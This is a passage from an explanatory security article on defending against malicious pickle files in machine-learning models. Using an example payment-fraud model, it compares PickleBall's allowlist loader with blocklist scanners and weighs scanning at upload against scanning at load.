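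Take an invented library with a class called `PaymentModel`, which contains a `WeightTable`. PickleBall would analyse it as follows:

1. It starts with `PaymentModel`. The class has no special instructions for rebuilding itself, so PickleBall permits the class and adds its subclasses and the types of its contents to a queue.
2. It takes `WeightTable` from the queue. This class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a function called `read_weights`, so PickleBall permits a file to import and call that function.
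3. It examines the types of the arguments that `read_weights` receives, and continues until the queue is empty.

The result is two lists, one of names a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. For the 16 libraries in the researchers' test, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 entries, while the call lists had at most 64. A pickle that names a function for running system commands fails to load because rebuilding a `PaymentModel` never requires such a function.

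PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces the lists. If a file imports a name that isn't permitted, the loader substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues. An error occurs only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This lets some models work even when the analysis has missed a type, for example when the type belongs to an old training setting that is still stored in the file but isn't used for predictions.

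The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. They made two of the malicious models themselves and took the rest from Hugging Face. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), which gave the same test results as they did with the normal loader. PyTorch's weights-only mode also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%).

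The difference came from a few libraries. Weights-only mode loaded every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, including Flair. PickleBall loaded 17 of Flair's 18 models, but 44 of the 51 harmless models it rejected came from two image recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. It rejected these mostly because the files and the library used different names for the same functions.

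PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and the analysis needs repeating only when the library changes. It increased the time to read a pickle by a median of 1.75%.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, which is good evidence that it stops the malware attackers were using at the time. It is weaker evidence that PickleBall would stop an intruder who knows which functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine those functions to do harm, though they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also checks only the pickle, not the other files in the package.

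Fraud-score would be a difficult case for PickleBall. Scikit-learn was not among the 16 libraries, and much of its tree code is compiled C code, which PickleBall can't analyze. The company would probably need to write part of the list by hand. Moving to skops would be simpler for a model that skops supports.

### Scanning for forbidden functions

A scanner looks for signs of malicious code and reports them. Most pickle scanners read the file's instructions without running them and check the names of the functions the file would call against a list of forbidden ones. Other scanners load the model in an isolated environment and monitor what it does.

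A list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because Python and its packages contain many functions that can run code directly or indirectly, and developers keep publishing new ones. An attacker needs only one that the list omits. A list of permitted functions is safer because any function missing from it causes an error instead of passing unnoticed.

In 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan, a scanner that reads files without running them, detected 75 of their 84 malicious files (89%), while ModelTracer, which runs them, detected 44 (52%). In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported that one of their attacks had a 63% evasion rate across scanners.

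These figures measure different things. Most of the files in the 2025 test were malware that earlier scans had already found on Hugging Face, which probably made the scanners look better than they are. Pradhan and colleagues built their files to avoid detection, and an intruder who has already broken into a company's registry to reach its payment system would probably do the same.

Scanners also raise false alarms. ModelScan flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models. On Hugging Face, a scanner marked parts of a popular Flair model as suspicious, and the researchers had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to confirm that it was safe. Few companies would do that for every warning, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

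The owners of fraud-score can get more from a scan than a public site can, because they know what their model should contain. They could list the functions named in a trusted copy of version 12 and require someone to review any later version that names a new one. Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can list the functions named in a pickle without running them, and it includes lists of permitted functions for some machine learning libraries. Comparing names is less useful if the model contains custom functions, because cloudpickle can store their code in the file and the names won't show what that code does.

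The scan also has to cover the rest of the package. A scanner that opens only `model.pkl` would miss the attack described in HiddenLayer's 2026 advisory, which uses `MLmodel` and an ordinary Python file.

### Scanning at upload and at load

Many companies would scan a model once, when someone uploads or registers it. The scanner would then check a malicious version 13 before anyone could approve it. But an intruder who overwrites version 12's files in storage bypasses registration, so the new files aren't scanned.

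| Change to fraud-score | Scan at upload | Scan at load |
|---|---|---|
| Someone registers a malicious version 13 | Examines the malicious file | Examines the malicious file |
| Someone overwrites version 12's files in storage | Examined only the original file | Examines the replacement |
| Someone moves "production" to an old version with altered files | Examined only the original file | Examines the altered files |
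| Someone swaps the files after download | Examined only the original file | Examines the new file only if the swap comes before the scan |

Scanning at load covers more of these changes, but every replica has to run the scanner each time it starts. The delay is probably acceptable for a small model. As with a signature check, the loader must use the copy that the scanner examined. The replica should not start if the scanner crashes, since a damaged or unusual file might have caused the crash. A scanner that runs the model to observe its behaviour should run on a separate, isolated machine instead of a replica with access to live payments.

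The company could instead scan version 12 once, at registration, and rely on the replicas' digest check to reject any file that changes afterwards. This would still let through a malicious file that the scanner failed to recognise.

The company should scan its stored models again whenever the scanner's rules are updated. A file that passed in March may fail in October because someone has since added a function to the forbidden list. If a version already in production fails, the company should assume that the code in that file has run on every machine that loaded it.
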